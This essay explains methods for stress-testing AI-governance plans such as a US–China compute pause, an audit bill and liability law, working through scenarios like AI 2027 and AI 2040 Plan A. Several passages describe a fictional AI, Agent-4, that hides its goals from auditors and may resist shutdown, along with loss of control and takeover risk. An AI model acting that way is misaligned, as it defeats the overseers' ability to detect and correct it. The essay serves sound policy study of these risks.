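A plan that needs the last of these must begin by the end of 2026 under the most optimistic estimates, and is already almost four years late under the most pessimistic. Its author can postpone the deal, accept weaker mechanisms (some might be ready within months), or have inspectors visit the data centres. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors at first, which is intrusive but doesn't require new technology.

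Counting back also reveals two political problems. The verification programme has to begin at least a year before the deal, and so probably before either government has decided that it wants one. Whoever seeks funding for the programme must persuade officials who do not yet support a pause. Chinese engineers would also have to trust equipment developed in America, or help to design it, before the two countries have agreed on anything. An author who starts the story with a summit in 2029 would miss both problems.

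### Planning as if the deadline were close

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI strategy as a grant-maker, suggested making questions like these more manageable by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. By transformative AI he means, roughly, systems that could dramatically speed up science and technology. He calls this approach "nearcasting", after election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if people voted today.

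In Karnofsky's main example, an imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can build such a system within about a year. It can delay deploying the system by 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a careless rival deploying one first. Karnofsky then asks what Magma should do. Because the rest of the world has barely changed, he doesn't have to guess who will be president in 2045 or what will have replaced present training methods.

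He starts there mainly because a future close to the present is easier to picture in detail, and because people will have the least time to think if transformative AI does come soon. Repeating the exercise every few years would also show which recommendations still hold as the world changes.

Nearcasting is a useful check on a plan for a pause that was worked out backwards from its ending. If the milestone were a year away, the parties would have no on-chip mechanisms and would have to rely on inspectors, satellites and informants. A plan that fails under those conditions depends on having more time, and its author should say how much.

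Nearcasting's main weakness, which Karnofsky acknowledges, is that it assumes extremely fast progress, since it takes today's world and adds transformative AI next year. If transformative AI takes ten years, unemployment, new laws and new weapons could change what governments want long before it arrives. Karnofsky also concedes that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. Nearcasting is therefore better for testing a plan than for choosing its ending.

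### Drafting the treaty

Writing a plan's legal text also makes it concrete. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, countries ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, countries must register every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored facility.

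A drafter has to choose numbers instead of just writing that the two countries "paused AI", and a reader can check those numbers against each other. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, so the limit on unmonitored chips fits the limit on training reasonably well. But a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s running at the same efficiency would reach the banned level in about 12 days, and the drafters say it is unclear how easily inspectors could find a site of that size.

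These numbers are also why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Each year, better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ calculations when the treaty begins would take 10²² a little over four years later, and developers could do it without any monitoring. A halt meant to last decades would fail long before its end unless the research also stopped. Someone who pictured the halt only as a ban on giant data centres could easily overlook this.

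An author who drafts the legal text also has to decide who can block a decision. In the draft, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, and its proactive decisions require consensus. The text has to make clear whether the consensus rule covers these inspections, because if it does, China could block an inspection in China. The agreement also needs a place for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

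A story is better at showing how people would respond to the rules. A country planning to cheat could see the treaty coming and hide chips in the months before the register opened. Companies could rush to finish large models before the ban. Once the treaty was in force, Chinese inspectors could refuse every American training run that needed their approval, and American inspectors could do the same in return. The treaty's text permits these refusals, but it takes a scene with an angry company and an approaching election to show whether the treaty would survive them.

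The draft also assumes that governments are willing to sign. It proposes building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, but a list of stages does not explain why a president would move from one to the next. Someone testing a treaty should do both kinds of writing, and test each important article in at least one scene where a government would rather not obey it.

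### Working back from failure

Kok et al. (2011) note that backcasting can start from pessimistic scenarios as well as optimistic ones. The psychologist Gary Klein turned the pessimistic version into a short exercise called the premortem. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out their reasons, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The exercise gives people who have kept quiet to avoid seeming disloyal permission to criticise.

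Advocates often support the premortem with an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events described as either past or future, and as either certain or only possible. Certainty mattered much more than timing. People who took an event as certain gave longer explanations, with a higher share of specific happenings. Klein later described the research as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the experiment did not test whether the reasons were correct. It supports telling a team "the treaty has collapsed" rather than "the treaty might collapse" as a way to get longer and more specific explanations.

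In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, did something similar for the whole AI transition. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines that AI has turned out very badly for the United States or for humanity, and looks for the causes. He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, a few people seizing power, and authoritarian states overtaking democracies. He guesses that a bad outcome would be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures adding up, with no single cause.

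His example of a hot mess starts with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows data centre construction, computing power runs short, and companies save it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and a panicked American government stops the general release of new models, so only the laboratories and security services have the best systems. China gives up open models and begins a secret push of its own, until one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

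The government's ban in this story is meant to prevent one disaster but helps cause another. Barak sees this as a general problem, because restricting access to AI makes misuse harder but concentrates power, while spreading access does the reverse. Someone who tests a plan against only one danger will probably miss how it affects the others.

Barak is equally suspicious of a pause. Companies forbidden to train new models might compete harder to sell the ones they have, and states might race to get as close as possible to the legal limit. A pause could also protect the leading laboratories from competitors. Cheats might disguise training as the ordinary running of a model, and the first step of monitoring in the MIRI draft is to tell the two apart. Barak still thinks that verification research is worth doing and that a verified pause should remain an option. He works for OpenAI, which a pause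 would restrict, but readers can assess these possible failures without relying on his judgement.

Barak wrote his essay alone, so it lacks the independent lists that Klein's exercise collects, and he was not testing a particular treaty. A team could start with the failures he describes, add its own, and turn each one into a condition on the good ending. For example, the halt might prevent superintelligence but leave only a few laboratories and security agencies in control of the best existing models. If the team considers that a failure, it has to specify in its ending who else can use those models. Barak would include courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens, so that they can monitor the people in charge.

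## Writing the plan forward and finding where it fails

Working backwards gives a plan its deadlines and a checkable ending. The writer then writes forward from today to see whether the plan still reaches that ending once everyone it affects has responded. Turner and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explain this mostly through examples, but the order of work is clear enough to list as steps.

1. **Fix the starting conditions.** Choose a date and write down what AI can do, who leads and by how much, and what each government knows. Then sketch what would happen without the policy, so that there is something to compare the plan with.
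2. **Insert the policy.** Say who adopts it, when, and in what words.
3. **Ask "what happens next?"** Write one short period, perhaps six months, before thinking about the following one.
4. **Ask "is the world in equilibrium?"** At the end of each period, go through the actors and check whether any of them could do better by acting differently.
5. **Mark what is stipulated.** Separate the events that the writer simply decided on from those that follow from someone's interests or from a model.
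6. **Go back and repair.** When a step fails, change the policy and rewrite everything after the change.
7. **Ask "what if?"** Alter one assumption at a time and see whether the ending survives.

Kokotajlo and his co-writers wrote *AI 2027* forward in time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending they had not chosen in advance. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. Writing forward is harder for someone testing a plan, who has an ending in mind. The group found this when they wrote the more hopeful of the two endings, where they had to steer towards a good outcome from a difficult position.

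### Checking for equilibrium

The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. Writers often skip this check because they are thinking about the two governments that signed the deal and forget everyone else. Here are some moves that other people might make a month after the United States and China sign a pause:

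| Actor | What would serve its interests | What the plan then needs |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer with idle data centres | Suing the government for the lost business | Compensation, or a statute that will stand up in court |
| A chip maker whose orders have collapsed | Selling to countries outside the deal | Export rules that both governments enforce |
| A rich state that has not signed | Offering data centres and high salaries to researchers with nothing to train | A reason for that state to join |
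| A presidential candidate | Promising to leave the deal and bring back the jobs | A benefit that voters notice before the election |

The writer also needs to check whether the signatories would keep the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing would gain 30 points from a secret project that went undiscovered and lose 50 points from one that was found. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected value of cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 30 − 80*p*. Honesty is worth zero, so Beijing does better by cheating whenever *p* is below 37.5 per cent. A writer who has Beijing keep the deal is therefore claiming that inspectors would catch at least three secret projects in eight, or that Beijing has some other reason to be honest. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation replaces "China complies" with a claim that an expert on inspections can dispute.

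Actors sometimes miss their best move because they are ignorant or cannot coordinate. Turner and Kokotajlo allow for this, but they want the writer to explain why an actor misses it. A tabletop exercise, in which people play the different actors, helps at this step because each player looks after one set of interests.

### Stipulations, repairs and "what if?"

A plan has to stipulate at least that somebody adopts it, but further stipulations that slip in later cause trouble. Plan A stipulated only that America would act wisely, so it needed a reason for China to agree. According to *Introducing Plan A*, this was among the parts its writers spent the most time trying to justify. One argument was that China was losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Readers can dispute that argument, but they would have nothing to discuss if the plan simply stipulated that China agrees.

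A useful check is to mark each major event in the margin with S if the writer stipulated it, I if it follows from the actors' interests, or M if it comes from a model or data. If the S's cluster where the plan was about to fail, the writer has assumed the result.

Repairs can go wrong in the same way, because a repair improves a plan only if it changes something that the people following the plan can do. The AI Futures Project repaired its pause with a verification programme, which a government could fund. It could instead have written the two countries as more trusting, but that would have kept the story smooth without improving the plan.

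For the last step, Turner and Kokotajlo suggest asking what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if AI takes longer to arrive and China has time to build its own chip supply. Their group has rerun *AI 2027* with changes of this kind. In the original story, a fictional company called OpenBrain dominates the American race, and in the slowdown ending it discovers that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind and explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted the shutdown. Any plan that relies on the leading company switching off a dangerous system should be tested against both changes, first separately and then together.

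### What writing forward exposes

Turner and Kokotajlo list six weaknesses that this work tends to reveal, with an example of each. They admit that the examples are simplified.

Some proposals turn out to be "applause lights", proposals made mostly of values nobody opposes. Suppose someone calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). To describe the governing body's first meeting, the author has to decide which countries belong, whether India gets more votes than Luxembourg, and what happens if the majority wants to train a model that the host country considers dangerous. An author who can answer these questions has a real proposal, and Turner and Kokotajlo don't claim that every such call is empty.

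Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Proposals to retrain displaced workers, for example, draw on earlier waves of automation, which created new kinds of jobs. Turner and Kokotajlo test retraining by imagining AI that automates all knowledge work. Displaced workers could move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers specifically want a human. But there may not be enough of those jobs, automated researchers may soon solve robotics, and the companies renting out AI labour will want to sell it for the new jobs too. Turner and Kokotajlo conclude that retraining is a bad proposal. That conclusion depends on the starting conditions, because retraining could still work if AI left large parts of office work to people for 20 years. A defender of retraining should say which parts those would be.

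A plan may also stop at its goal without considering the consequences. The standard example is "beat China to AGI", which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern challenges in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. He grants that America might win by a year or two, but argues that the win would show every other country that AGI is possible, and they could copy or steal much of the method. China would declare a national emergency and start racing in earnest. He asks, "Then what?" America could use its lead to hack Chinese AI projects, get approval for air strikes on them, share the technology to placate Beijing, or grow rapidly for a year before China catches up. He wants supporters of the race to say which of these they have in mind, who would carry it out, and why a government would do it when easier stopgaps were available.

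Gwern compares their position to that of the Manhattan Project's leaders once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programmes. The original reason for hurrying had gone, and the bomb was bound to make other countries want one. He also rejects the answer that the AGIs will think of something, since the AGIs may only suggest options that the winners have already ruled out. Supporters of racing might reply that the leader would spend the year making its systems safe, or would use the lead to bargain for a treaty from a position of strength. A writer could play out either reply, starting with what Beijing does in the first month.

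The equilibrium question is designed to catch optimistic assumptions about incentives. Turner and Kokotajlo's example is an international safety agreement whose author forgets that the signatories would otherwise be racing, and so are probably looking for a way out.

Two parts of a story can be inconsistent with each other, as when the pause depended on missing equipment. A policy can also be inconsistent with its author's own forecast, for example if the author expects superintelligence in two years but proposes a regulator that needs three years to hire its staff.

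The remaining weakness is that a policy can work as intended and still miss the main problem, as in Turner and Kokotajlo's example of liability law.

### Is the liability example fair?

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, even if it was not careless. Turner and Kokotajlo add such a law, passed in 2026, to the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to do AI research 50 times faster, but does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned. OpenBrain may lose control of the system if it carries on, but shutting it down would give up the lead over DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company two months behind. The law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it has little effect on this choice. OpenBrain has to decide long before any court could hear a case, and there may be no courts left if it loses control completely.

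This test uses the setting where liability is weakest. People who support liability often have a different threat model (an account of what could go wrong and how). Many worry mainly about misuse, including the cyberattacks that *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* lists among the dangers that leading laboratories' safety policies already cover. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down the computers of 40 hospitals. The hospitals sue the developer and win. Insurers then charge more to cover developers with weak safeguards, so the other developers improve theirs. Liability can work in this case because the courts are still open and everyone follows their own interests.

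Liability has limits even here, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would not spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be worth five times its price to society. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and the expected damage, up to the amount that insurers could pay.

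Liability therefore does well against misuse on the scale of the hospital attack, less well against larger disasters, and badly against a race to build misaligned systems. A supporter might reply that the threat model was wrong, or that liability was only ever one part of a larger package, and Turner and Kokotajlo accept both replies. They criticize people who expect a race and misalignment but recommend liability anyway. This is a fair criticism of those people's reasoning, but it gives no grounds for opposing liability law.

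### A test for small policies

Most policies are small, so inserting one into the expected future will usually leave the ending unchanged. Turner and Kokotajlo don't count that as failure. They suggest looking for a scenario in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the expected story to reach it.

This bill and its numbers are invented. The bill requires every frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety policy when it releases a model, and publishes a summary.

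In the world of *AI 2027*, this bill would have no effect at the critical moment. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 only inside the company, so the auditor has no reason to look at it. The yearly timetable is also far too slow, because OpenBrain is working at 50 times the normal speed and does about a year's worth of research every week. The equilibrium question exposes another fault, since the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors who find problems will lose customers.

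The drafters can repair all of this. They can extend the audit to models in internal use, require one whenever a model passes a set level of capability, and have a regulator assign the auditors. None of these changes bends the story, because they are changes to the bill. But the repaired bill still depends on three things that the drafters cannot guarantee:

- The auditor finds the problem, even though Agent-4 may be hiding its goals. Say there is a 40 per cent chance.
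- Someone with the power to stop OpenBrain acts on the report. Say 50 per cent, if the auditor finds the problem.
- OpenBrain can still contain Agent-4 and keep it shut down despite the pressure from DeepCent. Say 50 per cent, if someone acts.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10 per cent chance that the audit changes the outcome. The story needs less change than that figure might suggest, because *AI 2027* already has an ending in which OpenBrain learns the truth about Agent-4 and shuts it down. The auditor would only have to provide that evidence in a version where OpenBrain had missed or ignored it. In the rerun with two competitors a month behind and an Agent-4 that resists, the story would have to change much more, because OpenBrain could hardly risk acting on the same report.

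The bill needs almost no changes to work against misuse. An auditor finds that a company skipped the cyberattack tests that its own policy required. The regulator delays the release for six weeks while the company runs the tests and fixes the problems they reveal, and the attack on the hospitals never happens. Boaz Barak's essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, argues for restrictions narrowly tailored to specific, measurable risks. Audits suit risks of that kind because it is easier to measure whether a model can break into a hospital network than whether it has hidden goals.

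Supporters of the bill should therefore present it mainly as protection against misuse. If audits are cheap, a 10 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe is well worth the money, though it would be reckless to rely on audits alone. Either of two changes could improve those odds. Better tests that raised the auditor's chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent would raise the overall chance from 10 to 15 per cent. Giving the regulator a clear duty to suspend dangerous systems might raise the chance that someone acts from 50 to 90 per cent, which would raise the overall chance from 10 to 18 per cent.

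### Leaders who ignore their interests, and powers nobody has

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the equilibrium question is useless with leaders like Donald Trump. The reader cited tariffs and incoherent export controls as policies driven by ego or whim, and imagined Xi Jinping insulting Trump's AI policy on national television. The insult might change American policy a great deal without changing either country's interests.

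Kokotajlo replied that he uses the question as a sanity check and does not claim the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major actor acts against its incentives, that counts against the plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out. The planner can argue that the president will probably behave irrationally in the way the plan requires, and readers can judge that argument.

That is a good answer for plans that need a leader to act against his interests. It is less useful for plans that would fail if a leader did so. For example, a treaty that suits both countries could collapse over the insult on television. It is best to treat the insult as another "what if?" and check whether anything in the treaty, such as inspectors already at work in both countries, would keep it going for the few weeks it took tempers to cool.

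Another reader thought that scenarios rest on too many unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them, and who will comply without being forced. The reader argued that if nobody has legitimate authority to pause, verify or enforce during a race, the scenario is fiction, and adding detail will not help. It needs to explain who can act, when, and what they would lose by acting.

This objection holds for many plans, but a scenario can begin without the necessary authority and show a law or treaty creating it. For every order in the story, the writer should be able to name the person who gives it, the law that allows it, the people who carry it out, and what they do if someone refuses. Suppose the regulator in the audit example orders OpenBrain to suspend Agent-4. OpenBrain asks a court to block the order, and a judge with no technical staff has two days to decide. Meanwhile,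 the company's executives call the White House to warn that DeepCent is about to take the lead. If the writer cannot think of anyone with both the power and the motive to enforce the order then, the bill needs another clause, and the 50 per cent chance that someone acts was too high.

### Writing it up

A finished scenario is hard to use because a reader cannot tell which events the writer is sure of or which ones matter. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* because readers had misunderstood the date in the title. The project explained that 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have only a 20 per cent chance.

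Confidence labels help prevent this. The writer puts a rough probability, or a defined term such as "likely", beside each major step and dates the estimate, because estimates change. By the time of the Lawfare podcast episode *Scaling Laws Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

Labels can also mark the details that could easily have been different. A story might include a scandal in March 2028 because the plan needs the public to become alarmed, though any alarming event that spring would do. Without a label, critics will focus on why that particular scandal is implausible. Zvi points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely. Turner and Kokotajlo recommend putting this kind of information in footnotes, expandable boxes and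 supplements, as in *AI 2027*.

The most useful addition is a list of the assumptions the plan depends on. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for making one, which RAND developed for the US Army when it was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Soviet Union collapsed. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps: find the important assumptions, work out which of them could fail within the planning period, define signposts, define shaping actions, and define hedging actions.

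The team calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. They found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. One was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. This was not important, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone. Another was that American long-range weapons would work, and the doctrine would fail without it. An assumption's importance does not depend on how likely it is to be wrong. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions A Fatal Oversight* gives two examples from the Iraq war. The planners expected a force of Iraqi expatriates to help with security. They were wrong, but it hardly mattered because the force had fewer than 1,000 people. They also assumed that Iraq's officials and police would stay at their posts. If they did not, the occupiers would have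 hundreds of thousands of jobs to fill.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues advise looking at each choice in the plan and asking what would have to be true for it to be the right one. In the audit bill, the regulator assigns auditors, which makes sense only if there are enough qualified people who don't work for the developers. The RAND team also asked experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years and had to work out what the Army should now be doing. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions they chose showed what they thought might have changed.

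Someone testing the audit bill could try this with colleagues who imagine waking up in 2032. One of them might ask whether the AI companies are still private. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that an American government worried about AI might take the companies over, and asked the group to list its political assumptions. A law about hiring independent auditors might have very little effect if the government owned the company.

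Each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable then gets its own entry. A signpost is a sign that the assumption is failing, a shaping action makes it more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. For the audit bill, the entries might look like this:

| Assumption | Chance it holds | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors can find hidden goals in a capable model | 40% | They miss flaws that researchers planted in a test model | Pay for research on detection | Require secure containment even for models that pass |
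| Someone acts on a bad report | 50% | The regulator ignores the first one | Give the regulator a duty to suspend the system | Send every report to legislators as well |
| The developer can contain the system and afford to stop | 50% | A rival closes to within a month | Seek matching rules in China | Rehearse an emergency shutdown |

Dewar and colleagues decide when to take an action by comparing how much warning a signpost would give with how long the action takes. If the signpost would appear early enough, the action can wait. Research on detection takes years, and a planted flaw that auditors miss might come to light only months before a crisis, so the research has to begin now. Rehearsing a shutdown takes days, so it could wait for a signpost.

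In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar suggests presenting the list with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." Readers then tend to notice what is missing. His evidence that the method works is thin, as he partly concedes, because it is hard to count the surprises a plan avoided. He describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out, and the market fell before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. The company was less surprised than it would have been, but still not fully prepared.

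Finally, the write-up needs a short summary. Plan A runs to 90 pages as a PDF, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained* (2026), and one commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum had always struggled to understand who such documents were for, since politicians would find much of the content too strange. The AI Futures Project said when it released Plan A that summaries did not do it justice. That is true of the reasoning, which depends on the detail. But Turner and Kokotajlo had themselves advised giving busy policymakers a clear list of the main ideas, and a minister with five minutes will otherwise read the first two pages and stop. For the audit bill, a summary could be as short as this:

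> This bill mainly protects against misuse, by giving the regulator a chance to delay a release with weak safeguards. If a company is about to lose control of an AI system, the bill has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of changing the outcome. That chance depends most on whether the regulator is willing to stop the leading developer. If auditors keep missing flaws planted in test models, no one should rely on the bill to prevent a loss of control.

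## A worked example: the AI 2040 Plan A scenario

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They recommend the plan to governments and predict what would happen if governments adopted it. The story follows the rule described earlier by stipulating that the United States acts wisely and having every other country pursue its own interests.

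In *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for company executives, Hamamoto (2026) reports that Larsen started the project and had the final say over its content. Dean led the work on verification and modelled the economy, Halstead modelled covert projects, and Kokotajlo supplied many of the central ideas. The guide is a second-hand source that Hamamoto produced with help from AI, but he reread the scenario and its supplements in October 2026 and listed the mistakes in his earlier version. The scenario team has also revised its text since July, which may be why some published figures for the same year disagree.

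### From the 2028 election to superintelligence

In 2027 the AI companies are richer and their agents can do more, but daily life has not changed much. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that makes little difference. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, people have begun to notice what AI is doing to jobs, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The next president can let the companies race, slow them slightly, sabotage China's projects, seek a deal with China to slow AI development, or stop it.

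The scenario's dates may already be too late. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that real events will probably move a bit faster than the scenario does. He puts even odds on AI fully automating the companies' AI research by the end of 2028, before the winner of that election takes office and before anyone in the scenario proposes the deal.

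In the story, the new president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Chinese leaders have been worrying about unrest, job losses and AI systems that nobody controls, and they fear what America might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. The deal also lets China catch up on research methods, because American companies have to publish theirs, while America keeps its lead in chips. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China, and he would accept a version that asked for more in return.

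The checks in the first year are crude. First, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them. Within a year the two governments have accounted for every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. All new training stops, though companies can keep serving customers with existing models. Each side fits devices to the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training, so engineers must have started developing them before the deal. By the end of the year most of the world has joined a body called the Consortium.

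Training resumes in 2030. The same companies build the models, but in data centres that the other country can audit. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both governments raise it at the same rate. Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* adds that anyone in the world can use the resulting systems.

Output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, as AI takes over desk work and factories mass-produce robots. Governments worry that growth this fast will upset the balance between countries, so they limit it to about one doubling a year by issuing permits for compute and robots. They also confine much of the new industry to special economic zones that all parties can monitor. Permit fees pay for a citizen's dividend, which replaces the wages Americans have lost.

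In 2035 AI matches or beats the best human experts in every field, and governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. Developers keep these systems in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them. The pause is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment. The researchers first retrain the systems until they are honest in ordinary circumstances, then have enormous numbers of these AIs design systems that will stay honest in unfamiliar circumstances. The 2038 chapter is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science", and in 2039 people begin to trust the AIs.

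Governments hand over some of their powers to AI in 2040. Alexander's example is an AI that controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to fire them for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders still make everyday policy. Developers then resume their careful progress toward superintelligence. According to Hamamoto, people could no longer shut down all the AI systems by this point. Anyone who requires a good ending to leave people able to reverse their decisions would have to count the last chapter as a failure or change the requirement.

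The authors chose a delay of about ten years because waiting longer has its own dangers. Alexander lists several:

- The deal could collapse, as arms control agreements have.
- A covert project would eventually catch up. The team calculates that this would take somewhat more than a decade.
- Chips and training methods keep improving, so that a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous AI. No inspector could find every machine of that size.
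- Pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters that AI might help prevent remain possible for as long as people wait.

Kokotajlo says the group also modelled the best length for the delay. When 80,000 Hours asked, he could not remember the answer but thought it was close to ten years, which was also a round number. He would adjust the length as the decade went on. For example, governments could extend the delay if alignment were going badly in 2039.

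### The four principles

Four principles guide the Consortium from 2030, and Kokotajlo lists them roughly in order of importance. The first is to buy time. Governments forbid an intelligence explosion and slow AI development whenever they are not confident that the next systems will be safe. Kokotajlo expects that researchers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to restart a training run with a different design. In a race, a developer that stopped for this would fall behind.

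The second is total research transparency. Companies publish records of what happens in their training data centres, including how they shape a model's values. Conversations with customers stay private. Companies also keep the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, private so that terrorists cannot remove its safeguards. Kokotajlo compares the published records to the ingredients list on food. Outside experts could check a company's claim that its AI was loyal to nobody in particular by looking at how it was trained. They might also discover that a president had secretly ordered an AI to be loyal to him.

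Wide diffusion, the third principle, follows largely from the first two. When the leaders go slowly and publish their methods, companies in other countries can catch up. By the mid-2030s, dozens of companies have AI about as good as the best, and none can dominate the rest.

The fourth principle, reversibility, addresses a danger the deal creates. Companies keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before and go faster than if nobody had signed. The two sides therefore agree that the compute built since the deal was signed will be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or each could build its new data centres within easy reach of the other's forces, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada. AI 2040 Plan A calls this arrangement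 "mutually assured compute destruction".

The Consortium also prefers progress that can be reversed. It tries to hold back improvements in methods, which can't be recalled once everyone has read about them, and to get most of its progress from bigger computers, which governments can switch off. This makes the destruction of data centres more important, because a new race would use those bigger computers.

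### The plans the authors rejected

The authors also wrote short scenarios for four other choices that the president could make in 2029.

- Plan D is to race. Companies go through the intelligence explosion at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 per cent of their resources on safety. They automate coding in early 2030 and reach superintelligence about a year later.
- Plan C is to "burn the lead". The leading American developer slows down by a few months to work on safety, but no more than it can afford while staying ahead of China.
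- Plan B is to fight. America sabotages Chinese AI projects to lengthen its lead, and uses the extra time for safety. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.
- Plan S is to shut it all down. Governments forbid new frontier models for at least several years but let people go on using the existing ones.

The six authors disagree about how bad some of these are. Hamamoto gives their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI takes over under Plan C: roughly 70 per cent for Larsen and Kokotajlo, about 50 per cent for Lifland and Dean, about a third for Halstead and about 20 per cent for Greenblatt. People can therefore agree on Plan A while disagreeing considerably about the danger it is meant to avert.

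The AI Futures Project is closest to undecided about Plan S. In the discussion under its announcement, it calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Plan S is also simpler, so officials with no expertise in AI would be less likely to get it wrong. The AI Futures Project still prefers Plan A because it expects any international deal to break down eventually. If a shutdown collapsed after ten years, alignment researchers would have had only old models to study, and the race would resume with alignment less well understood than under Plan A.

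One contributor to the project suggested reversing Plan A's approach by letting research on methods continue while limiting the supply of chips. He thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with the published one. The variant would leave fewer data centres to destroy if the deal failed, but a covert project would benefit more from each improvement in methods.

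### What the authors decided and what they derived

The table marks the main steps as stipulated (S), derived from the actors' interests (I), or supported by a model or data (M). Some of the entries are debatable.

| Step | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, AI automates AI research in 2030 | M | A forecast. Larsen gave roughly even odds to progress at least this fast when the project began |
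| AI dominates the 2028 election | I | Voters worry about their jobs, and candidates want votes |
| The president seeks a deal and admits Chinese inspectors | S | The authors' rule about America |
| China accepts | I | It is losing the race, and it can check that America complies |
| American companies publish their research | S | They would rather keep it secret, so the government forces them |
| Inspectors account for about 99 per cent of compute | M | Sales records, satellite images and rewards for coming forward |
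| A covert project needs more than a decade | M | Halstead's modelling |
| Other countries join | S and I | They gain access to AI, but the story skips most of the bargaining |
| Output grows by half in a year, then doubles yearly | M | The authors' economic model |
| The deal lasts until 2040 | S and I | American presidents stay wise, and leaving becomes more expensive |
| Researchers solve alignment | S | The authors argue that it is possible, but nobody knows how hard it is |

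By the method's standards, China's acceptance of the deal in Plan A is well supported, because China wants the same thing in every story and its answer changes with the offer. In the stories for Plans B, C and D, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and China turns down every deal. In Plan A, the United States lets them in and China agrees. But the same people wrote all of these stories, so a specialist on China might say they have misjudged what Beijing wants.

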